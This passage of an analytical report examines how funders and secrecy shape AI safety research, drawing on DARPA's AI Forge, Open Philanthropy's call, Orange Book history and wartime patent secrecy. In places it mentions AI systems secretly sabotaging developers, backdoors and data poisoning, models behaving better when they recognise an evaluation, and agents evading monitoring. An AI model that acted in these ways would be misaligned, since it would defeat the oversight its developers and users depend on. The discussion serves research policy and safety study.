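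Under the program's open-source terms, a team that builds a good test for deception to satisfy a defense agency would have to share it, and an alignment researcher in another country could then use it for a different purpose. The program may also bring new people into AI safety. Its participants include Kennesaw State University and the University of Kansas Medical Center Research Institute, as well as the universities with the largest AI departments. If a call persuades a computer security researcher to try AI safety for the first time, any loss falls on another field.

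Some people who want more alignment research have welcomed the program for another reason. *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report* shares DARPA's announcement on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, and calls the effort a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military applications. On this view, agencies would still deploy AI if AI Forge didn't exist, but with less safety research behind it.

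The claim that industry neglects this work is plausible for certification standards and classified data. It is weaker for interpretability and for defenses against attackers, because leading AI companies have published research on both for years and have commercial reasons to continue. DARPA doesn't give figures for what companies spend on any of the 15 challenges, so it's hard to know how much of the work would be new.

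### What earlier defense calls asked for

Defense agencies used calls to influence AI research long before AI Forge. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined Defense Department calls from late 2007 to late 2023. They downloaded 46,175 solicitations from the government's grants website and kept the 9,292 from the department. Discarding everything that wasn't a PDF left 7,187 documents.

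They then used software to decide what to read closely. They built a searchable database, grouped calls that the department had reissued from year to year, and sorted passages into 40 topics based on the words they contained. They closely read three recurring programs that the department describes as basic research, and a selection from 101 DARPA documents found by searching for "AI". They interpreted selected calls and didn't measure how common any pattern was across all 7,187.

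Their main idea is mutual enlistment, in which the department and researchers each draw the other into their own plans. Researchers learn to describe problems as the department sees them, because this improves their chances of a grant. The department, in turn, describes its needs in terms of the techniques that excite researchers.

The calls contain examples of the department and researchers influencing each other. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship asks for ambitious "blue sky" research with no specific application in mind, but also requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs. Until about 2020, the department considered deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI models, unsuitable for military problems, and several calls prohibited it. As deep learning came to dominate the field, the department's calls increasingly treated AI as inevitable,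 even while they listed its flaws.

The fellowship's neuroscience topic shows how new priorities can displace a research question in a call for proposals. In 2016, the topic covered how to keep sleep-deprived soldiers thinking clearly and how devices connected to the brain could help people recover from brain injuries. In later years, most of the topic was about using neuroscience to inspire new kinds of AI, and the devices were for connecting soldiers to AI systems. This change in the calls doesn't prove that research on brain injuries shrank, since another program may have paid for it.

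Widder and colleagues also identify a recurring argument they call "one small problem". Funders praise a technique, point out that it doesn't yet work in realistic military conditions, and offer money to fix this. In a 2021 call, for example, the funder praised the success of reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, at chess and Go, but doubted whether it would work on practical problems. The interpretability challenge in AI Forge has the same structure. DARPA describes academic work on the causes of model behavior as promising, then says national security needs stronger evidence.

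A funder calling for research almost always has to explain what is missing, and its choice of gap shapes the research agenda. In 2011, one call used game theory as a starting point for the open-ended problem of modeling deception. By 2024, a topic in the same program was devoted entirely to generative adversarial networks, a single type of AI model. The 2024 topic leaves researchers much less room to redefine the problem.

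The study's biggest limitation is that it covers what the department asked for, not the research that resulted. The three researchers acknowledge that studying the awarded contracts would add to their work. One professor could win a fellowship by adding a paragraph about national security to a project they had already planned, while another could give up a question they cared about. The call would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the kind of grant and publication data that economists have used to study open calls.

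AI Forge probably affects research more than a broad fellowship does. Adding a paragraph to a proposal won't be enough, because the abstract has to address a single published challenge and the team must later demonstrate its results to the council. DARPA also hopes the program will lead AI companies to invest in these research directions themselves, so it's trying to influence the companies that helped it write the challenges.

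### How other funders frame their questions

Funders without a military purpose also steer researchers. *TAIS RFP* (2025) is a guide to a call for technical AI safety research from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving. The funder lists 21 research areas, with stars beside its favorites and daggers beside those where it has a high bar. It encourages applicants who are considering several areas to avoid the areas with daggers.

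Open Philanthropy's call is in some ways more prescriptive than DARPA's AI Forge. DARPA gives a driving question and some background for each challenge. Open Philanthropy adds eligibility criteria, features it would like to see and example projects. One of its favorite areas is control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would still work if an AI system were secretly trying to sabotage its developers. A proposal in this area must include one team that designs the safeguards, another that designs the attack, and tasks that resemble valuable real work.

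Open Philanthropy and DARPA can also ask for different research on what looks like the same topic. Both are interested in backdoors, which are hidden flaws that make a model misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger. DARPA is worried about an adversary who slips a few corrupted files into a huge training set, and it suggests, among other things, limiting how much such files can affect the model. Open Philanthropy mainly wants to use models with backdoors as a test case for models that become misaligned without anyone attacking them. Under its rules, therefore, the attacker has full access to the model and the defender can't keep the backdoor out. A project on limiting the influence of corrupted files would suit DARPA but would probably be ineligible for Open Philanthropy's money.

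The philanthropic call also has contested premises. In its area on jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, Open Philanthropy excludes cases where a model makes a mistake and wants ones where it competently pursues a harmful goal, because it expects mistakes to become less common as models get more capable. That is a reasonable bet for someone worried about future systems, but it is much less useful to an official who has to decide this year whether to rely on a model that confuses buses with trucks.

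Each funder therefore pays for some questions that the other leaves out, so the field is broader with both than with either alone. They also fund some of the same areas. Open Philanthropy was already offering money for research on backdoors and on controlling untrustworthy models a year before AI Forge began, so a problem that industry neglects may still have a funder. In those areas, DARPA is more likely to add researchers and computing power than new questions.

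Different people also influence the questions. Open Philanthropy's guide cites many published papers, and many of its example projects extend a specific experiment, so a researcher could influence that agenda by publishing work that the funder's staff admired. The most direct way to influence AI Forge's first list was to represent an AI company or an agency at the workshop.

The AI safety consortium at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had a more open membership. NIST set it up in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits to support the new US AI Safety Institute. Members signed a research agreement and contributed expertise to working groups on subjects such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. Outside researchers could therefore comment on the government's methods while it was still developing them, whereas AI Forge didn't give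 universities that opportunity before it published its first challenges. But NIST provided no research grants through the consortium, and it chose the working groups' subjects, largely based on tasks the White House had given it.

A change of government showed how much control the sponsor had. In March 2025, Will Knight reported in Wired that NIST had sent members of the AI Safety Institute's consortium a revised agreement. AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness were no longer among the skills NIST wanted from members, and NIST asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". A few months later, the AI Safety Institute became CAISI, which is AI Forge's third partner.

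## How sponsors define success: the case of computer security

A research sponsor also decides what counts as a good result. AI Forge, for example, asks for common benchmarks that agencies could use to certify AI systems. It's too early to see how such tests will affect AI safety research, but the Defense Department once did something similar for computer security. From the late 1960s it paid researchers to work out what a secure computer was. It then turned their answer into ratings and encouraged companies to build computers that would earn them. The ratings lasted until the late 1990s, long enough to see what happened to the research and the computers.

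### How the problem reached MITRE

Early computers ran one person's job at a time, so an agency could protect its secrets by locking the computer in a vault. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals, which meant one person's program could read or damage another's data.

The Air Force's Military Airlift Command carried mostly unclassified cargo and passengers, but it occasionally used the same aircraft and crews for classified missions. By 1970, the command wanted to keep classified and unclassified information on a computer that people without a security clearance could also use, according to Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). Lipner worked on the problem at MITRE and later managed a secure computing project at Digital Equipment Corporation, so he knows the history well but is also judging his own work.

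A Pentagon task force under Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had already studied such systems and reported in 1970 that the technology of the time couldn't protect classified information from users without clearance. The Air Force still needed a solution. Its Electronic Systems Division relied on MITRE for technical advice, so it gave the problem to MITRE's staff, who first looked for ways to avoid building a new operating system. They soon found that the problem was harder than it had seemed and would take a lot of research.

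In 1972 Major Roger Schell of the division commissioned a second panel, led by the consultant James Anderson. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that the panel put the cost of not having secure shared computers at $100 million a year and proposed an $8 million research program. The panel argued that almost nobody in universities or industry was doing work the Air Force could use, and complained that ARPA (now DARPA) was funding whatever interested its lead researchers, without a coherent plan for solving the problem.

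The Air Force could therefore reasonably claim to be adding a neglected question. It also drew at least one person away from another question. Marvin Schaefer, a mathematician at a defense contractor, had chosen to study Petri nets, a way of modeling processes that run at the same time. His manager reassigned him to computer security, as Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* He later used his earlier work in the design of a secure database.

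The Anderson panel also set out what researchers should build. Every time a program tried to reach a piece of data, a small part of the operating system would check whether to allow it. This part, the security kernel, had to meet three requirements:

- No program could get around it.
- No program could tamper with it.
- It had to be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

If the kernel worked, the rest of the operating system could be full of mistakes without putting secrets at risk. MITRE built a demonstration kernel with only about 1,000 instructions.

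### The Bell–LaPadula model

A kernel needs rules for deciding what to allow, and David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed these rules at MITRE. According to a talk summary from CERIAS, a security research center at Purdue University, Bell said his assignment was to produce a mathematical model of computer security, with no other details. The sponsor left the rules to them, but it had come to MITRE with a problem about keeping secrets, and the military already had a system for protecting secrets in paper documents.

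The Bell–LaPadula model copies the military's system of classification. Objects, such as files, have levels: unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. Subjects, which are users and the programs running on their behalf, have levels too. If L(s) is the level of a subject and L(o) is the level of an object, there are two main rules:

- **No reading up:** a subject may read an object only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
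- **No writing down:** a subject may write to an object only if L(o) ≥ L(s).

Bell and LaPadula's statement of the second rule was slightly more complicated, comparing the objects a subject can write to with those it can read at the same time. For a subject reading files at its own level, the result is the same.

The first rule is familiar from paper documents. The second guards against Trojan horses, programs that do something useful while secretly doing something else. Suppose an officer with a secret clearance runs a program that formats reports. Because the program runs on the officer's behalf, it can read the officer's secret files. Without the second rule, it could copy them into an unclassified file for a spy to read later.

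Bell and LaPadula also proved that security, as they defined it, could be checked one step at a time. If a computer starts in a secure state, and every change it allows leads from one secure state to another, it stays secure however many changes it makes. An evaluator could therefore check the rules for each kind of change instead of imagining every possible attack. This was a big improvement on hiring experts to break in, because experts who failed might just have missed the right attack.

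However, the two rules protect only secrecy. For example, a clerk with a confidential clearance might work at an office that keeps a secret payroll file and an unclassified staff directory.

| What the clerk tries to do | Do the two rules allow it? |
|---|---|
| Read the payroll file | No, because the file is above the clerk's level |
| Write to the payroll file | Yes, because the file is above the clerk's level |
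| Read the staff directory | Yes, because the directory is below the clerk's level |
| Write to the staff directory | No, because the directory is below the clerk's level |

Suppose the clerk knows where the file stores a friend's monthly pay and replaces $5,000 with $50,000. The payroll officer then runs the file and overpays the friend by $45,000. The clerk never sees the rest of the file, and no secret reaches anyone without clearance. But the file has lost its integrity, which means somebody has changed it in a way they shouldn't have.

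The full model also included a table of individual permissions, which an administrator could use to keep the clerk out of the file. But if the clerk's job included sending overtime hours to the payroll file, he or she would need permission to write to it, and the table couldn't block false entries without also blocking honest ones.

### From a model to a rating

The Air Force's program nearly ended in 1976, when its funding collapsed. Some senior Air Force executives believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving. Steve Walker, a program manager at ARPA, kept several of the projects going with his agency's money. The research might have stopped if it had depended on a single sponsor.

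Walker moved to the Pentagon in 1978, and the department changed its strategy. It would publish tests and let ordinary computer companies design products to pass them, instead of paying contractors to build special computers. Grace Nibaldi of MITRE wrote the first full scheme in 1979, with seven levels numbered 0 to 6. From level 2 upward, a product needed mandatory controls, which enforce rules like Bell and LaPadula's regardless of what individual users want. From level 4 upward, its developers also needed mathematical proofs.

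Walker proposed putting the evaluators in the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency that later became NIST. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) objected furiously, and in 1981 the department set up its evaluation center inside the NSA. A civilian center might have paid more attention to the needs of banks and other companies, although nobody can know whether it would have written different tests.

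The center published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for its cover, in August 1983. Schaefer, by then the center's chief scientist, describes an argument over its structure. Anne-Marie Claybrook of MITRE had proposed letting developers choose from separate lists of security features and types of evidence, depending on what a product was for. Schell, now the center's deputy director, wanted a short ranking from worst to best because purchasing officers did not know how to compare technical designs. Schell won, so the way the sponsor bought computers shaped even the form of its definition of security.

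MITRE staff developed the model, drafted the first rating scheme, helped write the Orange Book and then helped the government evaluate products. Their involvement in nearly every stage gave the work continuity that a series of short grants would probably have lacked. It also meant that people from the same organization helped define security and test whether companies had met that definition.

When the Defense Department prepared to make the Orange Book an official standard, some of its agencies objected that this would stifle research and experimentation. Others had different requests. The center's managers refused to reopen the text while they sought agreement. Schaefer writes that he and his colleagues had to defend criteria they knew were flawed. The book became a department standard in December 1985.

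### The reply from commercial practice

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, compared military and commercial ideas of security. Companies also have secrets, but they had worried about fraud and mistakes in their accounts for much longer. *Commercial Security*, a set of notes from the University of Cambridge, explains the idea behind Clark and Wilson's alternative. A company's data represents something real, such as the stock in a warehouse, so somebody can check the data by counting the stock.

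*The Clark-Wilson Model*, a University of Texas lecture, lists four requirements:

- The system must reliably identify its users.
- It must keep a log of who ran which program, and nobody should be able to get around the log.
- Users may change data only through approved programs that keep it consistent, which Clark and Wilson called well-formed transactions.
- Each user may run only certain programs. This supports separation of duty, in which a sensitive job needs more than one person.

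For example, if a bank starts the day with $10,000, takes in $3,000 and pays out $2,000, its records should show $11,000 at closing. A program that recorded a withdrawal without reducing the balance would fail this test. In the payroll office, the clerk could submit overtime hours through an approved program but couldn't type a new salary into the file. A second employee would have to approve any raise, and the log would record who had requested it.

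The military's evaluation center took the criticism seriously enough to co-sponsor a workshop on it that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. MITRE's researchers had already modeled integrity in the early 1970s, but secrecy remained the main concern. Their sponsor had less use for work on integrity, and the ratings gave companies little reason to pursue it.

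The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* pointed out in 1991 that a company could add Clark and Wilson's protections to a computer and still get no credit for them in its rating. A computer designed entirely around those protections might not qualify for a rating at all. The council argued that ratings that bundle features together tend to determine what companies build, because buyers ask for a rating and companies aim for it.

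Very ambitious projects had a similar problem. The government-funded LOCK project aimed for more security than the highest rating required, but the scheme had no way to reflect this. The ratings also fell behind the technology. Every computer the center had rated by then was evaluated without network software, although customers would connect many of them to networks.

### What buyers and attackers did

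The Orange Book expected companies to start with the lower ratings and work their way up. Lipner gives the number of evaluations the center completed in each class from 1984 to 1998.

| Class | Main requirement added at this class | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control who sees their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system keeps a record of what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Mandatory controls cover some of the system | 28 |
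| B2 | Mandatory controls cover the whole system, and developers look for hidden leaks | 6 |
| B3 | A simple kernel checks every access | 5 |
| A1 | Developers prove that the design fits the security model | 4 |

Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were in the top three classes, which the authors had considered the real goal. The number of products was even smaller, because some were evaluated several times. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had received a B2 rating or better.

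Part of the reason was that few customers wanted them. Companies didn't need the military's levels of clearance, and by 1990 it was clear that they wouldn't use mandatory controls. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original version of SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating. Its marketing staff later estimated that aiming for A1 instead of B3 would enlarge the market by 5% at best.

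Government buyers weren't much keener. Agencies would ask for high security, then waive the requirement when cheaper, newer products were available. Schaefer couldn't persuade the evaluation center's own director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any commercial product the center had rated.

Slow evaluations made this worse. Digital Equipment Corporation began planning an A1 system in 1981, but it wasn't ready for full outside testing until late 1989. By then, many customers had moved from large shared computers to individual workstations. Lipner, the manager responsible, canceled the system because he thought too few people would buy it. Export restrictions were another reason, since they would have made the system hard to sell even to close allies.

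The model also caused trouble in the kind of work it was designed for. The Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment tried it on a system for handling messages at several levels of secrecy. Lipner reports that the experiment showed that such a system was "almost unusable" and hard to use securely. For example, an officer reading a secret message about a ship's movements might want to send an unclassified reply about a dinner. Under the second rule, a program that has the secret message open can't write that reply, even though the reply contains no secrets.

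A system without exemptions was too rigid to use, so designers could exempt certain programs from the rule. A program that controls a shared printer, for instance, has to read top secret files and also send unclassified ones to unclassified queues. But the proof that the kernel enforced the rules did not show that exempt programs were safe, so each exemption weakened the mathematical case for trusting the system.

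In 1985 John McLean, also of the Naval Research Laboratory, challenged the mathematics itself with an imaginary computer, System Z, that responds to any request by lowering everything to the lowest security level. Nobody can then break the rule against reading up, because nothing is classified above anyone's level. System Z satisfies Bell and LaPadula's theorem, yet it lets anyone read every secret. McLean concluded in *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987) that no definition based only on secure states could be adequate.

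Experts disagreed about whether System Z refuted the model. Bell (1988) explained that he and LaPadula had created the model to help analyze designs before anybody built them, a more modest purpose than defining what every secure computer must do. Both criticisms came from a Navy laboratory, so the military paid for some of the best work on the standard definition's flaws as well as for the definition itself.

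The most damaging evidence came in the late 1990s, when independent researchers began finding and publicizing flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products did no better under attack than others. Lipner doesn't give a count of attacks, and most of the products had ratings in the lower Orange Book classes or under the international scheme that replaced it. This is therefore good evidence that ordinary ratings didn't make products safer, but poor evidence about the few systems rated B2 or higher. Schaefer still believes that those designs could resist many attacks that succeed against today's software.

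Lipner concludes that the Orange Book diverted researchers and companies into "blind alleys". It did get most major vendors to build basic features such as audit logs, though he thinks they might have done this anyway. His judgment about the researchers is plausible, but he doesn't measure what they would otherwise have studied. Some might have worked on integrity or networks, and others might not have worked on security at all.

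### The case for the military's money

Military sponsors also paid for research that industry had little reason to fund, such as formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a design or program does what its specification requires. Testing can't show this for a complicated program because there are too many possible inputs to try.

In the 1970s, government agencies that needed secure computers gave a series of grants to SRI International, a research institute in California. SRI's researchers used Robert Boyer and J Moore's theorem prover, a program that helps construct and check proofs. Donald Good developed another set of tools, Gypsy, at the University of Texas. MacKenzie and Pottinger conclude that computer security was the leading early use of formal verification, especially in the United States.

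The work was slow. In one early project, a trained specialist could verify between two and six lines of code a day. The program had more than 4,000 lines, so at that rate it would have taken one person between about 670 and 2,000 working days. Few companies would have paid for this when their customers weren't asking for it, but a sponsor with an unusual need and a long time horizon could pay for it.

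The sponsor's definition of success affected even the research on program verification. Verifying a program requires proving that the design fits the security model and then proving that the code follows the design. The Orange Book left the second step out of its A1 rating because nobody could do it for a large system. Boyer and Moore called the result a "travesty of mathematical proof", since one team could prove things about a design while another wrote code that did something else. Peter Neumann of SRI thought the compromise was sensible, because a perfect proof about the code is worthless if the design is wrong.

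Neumann was probably right about where to start, but companies trying to earn a rating had no reason to go further. In the mid-1990s, verification of secure systems was still mostly limited to designs. The evaluation center also made researchers convert approved tools to run on its own Multics computer, just as many people were moving to separate machines. Walker complained that the center was killing technologies it should have been promoting.

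Verifying code eventually became practical. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how DARPA used it in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. In 2013 DARPA hired professional attackers to test an unmanned Boeing helicopter. They gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere they liked.

Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer's software around seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. Researchers had proved that the code follows its specification and keeps parts of a system isolated from each other. The engineers first ran the old software on top of seL4, then split it into isolated parts and rewrote the most important ones. They expected the camera software to have flaws, so they left it in its own compartment.

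In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while corrupted camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its systems. The attackers had seen all the code and had full control of the camera's compartment. They compromised some of the helicopter's systems but couldn't make it unsafe to fly.

The seL4 kernel resembles the one the Anderson panel wanted in 1972. It is small, it controls what other programs can reach, and it doesn't need all of them to be trustworthy. But its proofs cover integrity as well as secrecy, so they can show that the camera software can't alter data it has no permission to change.

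The 1970s grants deserve only some of the credit, which belongs more to a tradition of ideas than to a particular American project. Researchers published the first seL4 proof in 2009, before HACMS began, using Isabelle, a tool that came from European universities. HACMS also had a better test of success than the Orange Book. DARPA asked whether skilled attackers could take over the helicopter, which is much closer to what a pilot cares about than whether a design conforms to a model.

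### What carries over to AI assurance

AI companies will probably respond to government ratings as computer companies did, by building what the ratings measure. If agencies rate a model on its resistance to corrupted data and the quality of its records, a developer could get a top rating without showing that the model gives honest advice. But ratings may have little effect if agencies are a small part of the market. Lipner concluded that the government wasn't a big enough customer to change how companies built computers, and most customers of the leading AI companies are outside government too.

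Slow evaluation would be an even bigger problem for AI, because AI companies often replace their models within months. One military network system took five years of evaluation to earn its A1 rating. AI Forge's frequent revisions should at least keep its challenges from becoming as outdated as the Orange Book did.

The idea of isolating software that nobody fully trusts applies well to AI. An agency could put an AI agent in a compartment like the one for the helicopter's camera, so that it couldn't reach the controls whatever it was trying to do. The Navy's difficulty would also apply. An assistant that reads confidential files and answers outside email is useful because it moves information between security levels, so it would need an exemption from the rule against writing to lower levels. Somebody would then have to show that the assistant could be trusted with secrets.

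Isolation can't establish that an assistant's advice is honest. The *Formally Verified Software* article acknowledges that its method works only for properties a system's structure can enforce. Bell and LaPadula could start from the military's existing rules for documents, which were precise enough to turn into mathematics. Alignment researchers have no comparable rules for what it means to pursue the aims people intend. A sponsor that needs a clear criterion for success may therefore choose a property easier to define, such as accuracy on a fixed set of tasks.

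Test results may also be less reliable for AI than for a kernel. DARPA warns that a capable AI agent might recognize an evaluation and behave better during it, which a kernel cannot do.

In one respect, AI safety is in a stronger position than computer security was in 1972. Companies and philanthropic funders already pay for research on many of the questions that government agencies fund, so a single agency's definition is less likely to dominate the field. But banks could point out what the military had missed in computer security because they already had accounts to protect. No customers yet face the alignment problems of much more capable systems, so none can report that a rating leaves out what they need.

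## What secrecy makes possible and what it withholds

Critics of the Orange Book could read it. McLean needed only the published model to invent System Z, and Clark and Wilson could compare the military's criteria with ordinary accounting practice. A government center that tests AI systems may not be free to publish its criteria or results, so outsiders may have nothing to criticize or build on. How much they lose depends on the type of restriction.

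### Four grades of restriction

Classified work is subject to the strictest secrecy. Officials classify information when they judge that its release would damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it, and in some cases even the research question is secret.

Controlled unclassified information is less sensitive than classified information, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy still requires agencies to protect it. Examples include technical data about military equipment and trade secrets that a company gave an agency for a test. People can handle it without a clearance if they have a lawful government purpose, but they can't publish it in a journal.

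Prepublication review at defense FFRDCs requires researchers to show the sponsor a finished paper or talk before releasing it. The sponsor can approve it, ask for cuts or block it.

Fundamental research is the most open grade. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), or NSDD-189, defines it as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The policy covers federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories. These results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", according to a statement from the Reagan Library (1985). If national security requires control, the agency must classify the results. COGR, an association of US research universities, says the agency must decide whether to classify before it awards the money.

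If a team discovers that a pattern painted on a truck's roof makes a drone's AI model fail to detect the truck, the project's classification level determines how far the finding can be shared.

| Grade | When the restriction takes effect | What other researchers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Classified work | Usually before the research starts | Nothing, unless they have a clearance and a need to know |
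| Controlled unclassified information | When the team receives protected data or produces a protected result | The finding, if they work on a related government project |
| Prepublication review | When the team has written a paper | Whatever the sponsor agrees to release, after a delay |
| Fundamental research | Never, unless the agency classifies the work | The whole finding, once the team publishes |

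A contract can move a project from one grade to another. Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021) explains that research with limits on dissemination doesn't count as fundamental. A professor who gives a sponsor the right to veto publication can therefore lose the directive's protection, even if the sponsor never uses the veto.

Where research is done also affects how freely it can be published. The Defense Department normally treats the basic research it funds as fundamental wherever it takes place, but applied research only if it takes place on a university campus. Lincoln Laboratory is off campus and does almost no basic research, so its scientists could run the same applied experiment as a professor at MIT and have much less freedom to publish the results.

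### Questions that need secret data

Some AI safety questions can't be answered in the open. A university researcher can easily test whether a model refuses to explain how to build a nuclear weapon. But if the model does explain, the researcher can't tell whether the explanation is right, because US law treats weapon design information as secret from the moment anyone produces it. A confident wrong answer is much less dangerous than a correct one, so someone with a clearance has to check the answer.

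The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, had worked with the AI company Anthropic for over a year on how to deploy the company's Claude models safely in top secret environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The two organizations then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and concerning ones. It has to distinguish a student asking about reactors from someone seeking help with a bomb.

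FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the NNSA drew up a list of signs of nuclear risk. To protect users' privacy, the developers tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts instead of real conversations, and the agency checked the results. The classifier was right 96% of the time, which would mean about 12 mistakes on 300 prompts.

That is a small test, and real users may phrase things differently. But Anthropic already runs the classifier on Claude's traffic and reports good early results in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. The company also planned to share the approach with other leading AI developers through an industry body. This is probably the best kind of outcome for secret research on AI safety, because it produced a useful safeguard while the weapons knowledge stayed inside the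 government. An outsider still can't check whether the NNSA's list is complete, since that would require the same secret knowledge.

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which extends secret testing to computer attacks. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), requires several agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

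Keeping this kind of test secret prevents developers from training a model on its questions, so a high score is more likely to reflect real ability. Secrecy also lets the test include flaws in software that agencies still use, which would be reckless to publish.

But outsiders cannot scrutinize a secret benchmark as McLean did the Bell–LaPadula model. If it measures the wrong thing, only the people who run it are in a position to notice. Agencies are supposed to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they decide how much to disclose. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that few people would object to the order's cybersecurity measures in isolation, but criticizes how little accountability comes with them.

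The benchmarking also covers only cyber capabilities. The order does not require agencies to test whether a model deceives its operators or pursues goals of its own. A model could fall well below the NSA's threshold and still have serious alignment problems.

The government's testing seems to go further than the order. The order doesn't authorize mandatory licensing, but *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". If this is right, officials have seen behavior in advanced models that worried them enough to intervene, and alignment researchers elsewhere don't know what it was.

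### What wartime secrecy did to invention

The harm secrecy does to research is hard to measure because there is no record of the work it prevented. US patent policy during the Second World War provides an unusual chance to measure it. In July 1940, Congress let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep their patent applications secret. Inventors who received an order couldn't disclose the invention, get the patent or appeal the order. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber, and lifted nearly all those still in force on a single day in November 1945.

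Technical staff from four agencies reviewed the applications. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to lift an order early. One official wrote at the time that the "natural tendency" was to play it safe and leave an order in place.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found records of 8,475 of the secret applications and used them in two comparisons. He first compared firms by the share of their wartime applications that the office had made secret. Firms that had experienced more secrecy in a field were less likely to patent there after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960.

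His estimates imply that a firm with half of its wartime patent applications in a field placed under secrecy became about 11 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than a firm with a tenth placed under secrecy. For firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the difference was about 27 points. Firms that did research for the government during the war showed no clear decline.

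Gross also examined how secrecy affected later inventors. Most secrecy orders ended at the same time, so an application from 1940 had usually been secret for years, while one from 1945 had been secret for only months. He compared secret patents with others from the same year and field. Among patents from firms and inventors without wartime research contracts, secret ones from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than secret ones from 1940 to be cited by a later patent. Applications that officials had reviewed but left public didn't show this pattern, so secrecy probably caused it, rather than the importance of the subject.

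Most of the gap came from patents filed three or four years after the original, and the gap then faded. Secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on inventions without permanently suppressing the ideas.

Gross searched the product catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. A typical edition included about 10% of the terms from applications that officials had never reviewed, but the 1944 and 1946 editions included almost none of the terms from secret applications. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

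The policy also did what Congress wanted. New technical words from secret patents did not become more common in books until 1945, which suggests that the secrets had mostly been kept.

These results have two caveats. A firm that stopped patenting might have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead, although Gross doubts this because the effect was strongest among small firms. The fields with the most secrecy also grew quickly before and after the war, so total invention may not have suffered much.

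AI safety researchers mostly want to publish rather than sell a product, so the effect may not be the same size for them. Which firms were hurt is more informative. Secrecy did the most harm to small firms and those without a government customer. The nearest equivalents today are university groups and small nonprofits, while an FFRDC with cleared staff is more like the wartime contractors. If agencies classified much of the work on, say, how AI agents evade monitoring, the centers could carry on and might see little sign of a problem, because the losses would be among outside researchers who moved to another subject.

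### Answers that outsiders can't see

Secrecy also hides which questions somebody has already answered. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, for example by sending a courier. In 1970 James Ellis, an engineer at Britain's code-breaking agency GCHQ, wrote a secret report arguing that they didn't need to share a key first. Three years later his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. The receiver multiplies two very large prime numbers and publishes the result, which anyone can use to encrypt a message. Decrypting it requires the two primes, and working those out from the published number is extremely hard.

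GCHQ kept this to itself and its allies. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in the United States, without knowing about Ellis's work. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman developed RSA, which is very similar to Cocks's method and became a foundation of secure communication on the internet. GCHQ didn't acknowledge its own discovery until 1997.

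The public had to wait only about four years for the method, and computers in 1973 were too slow to make much use of it anyway. But public researchers quickly found new uses for it, while GCHQ did little with it. Diffie and Hellman's paper included digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message. GCHQ's researchers don't seem to have thought of them.

Keeping an answer secret can also make outsiders suspicious of good work. In the 1970s, IBM designed a cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. Its researchers had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and designed the cipher to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept their reasons for the design secret. Because the NSA had helped review the cipher and some of its design choices were unexplained, some outside experts suspected a deliberate weakness. Eli Biham and Adi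 Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990. In 1994, Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed that the designers had known about it in the 1970s.

The same thing could happen in AI safety. A university team might spend two years developing a way to detect hidden goals in a model, unaware that a classified project had already found how to defeat it. Another team might avoid a question because they wrongly assume the NSA has answered it. A funder looking for neglected questions would have the same difficulty because it can't see classified work.

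### How universities separated secret work from the campus

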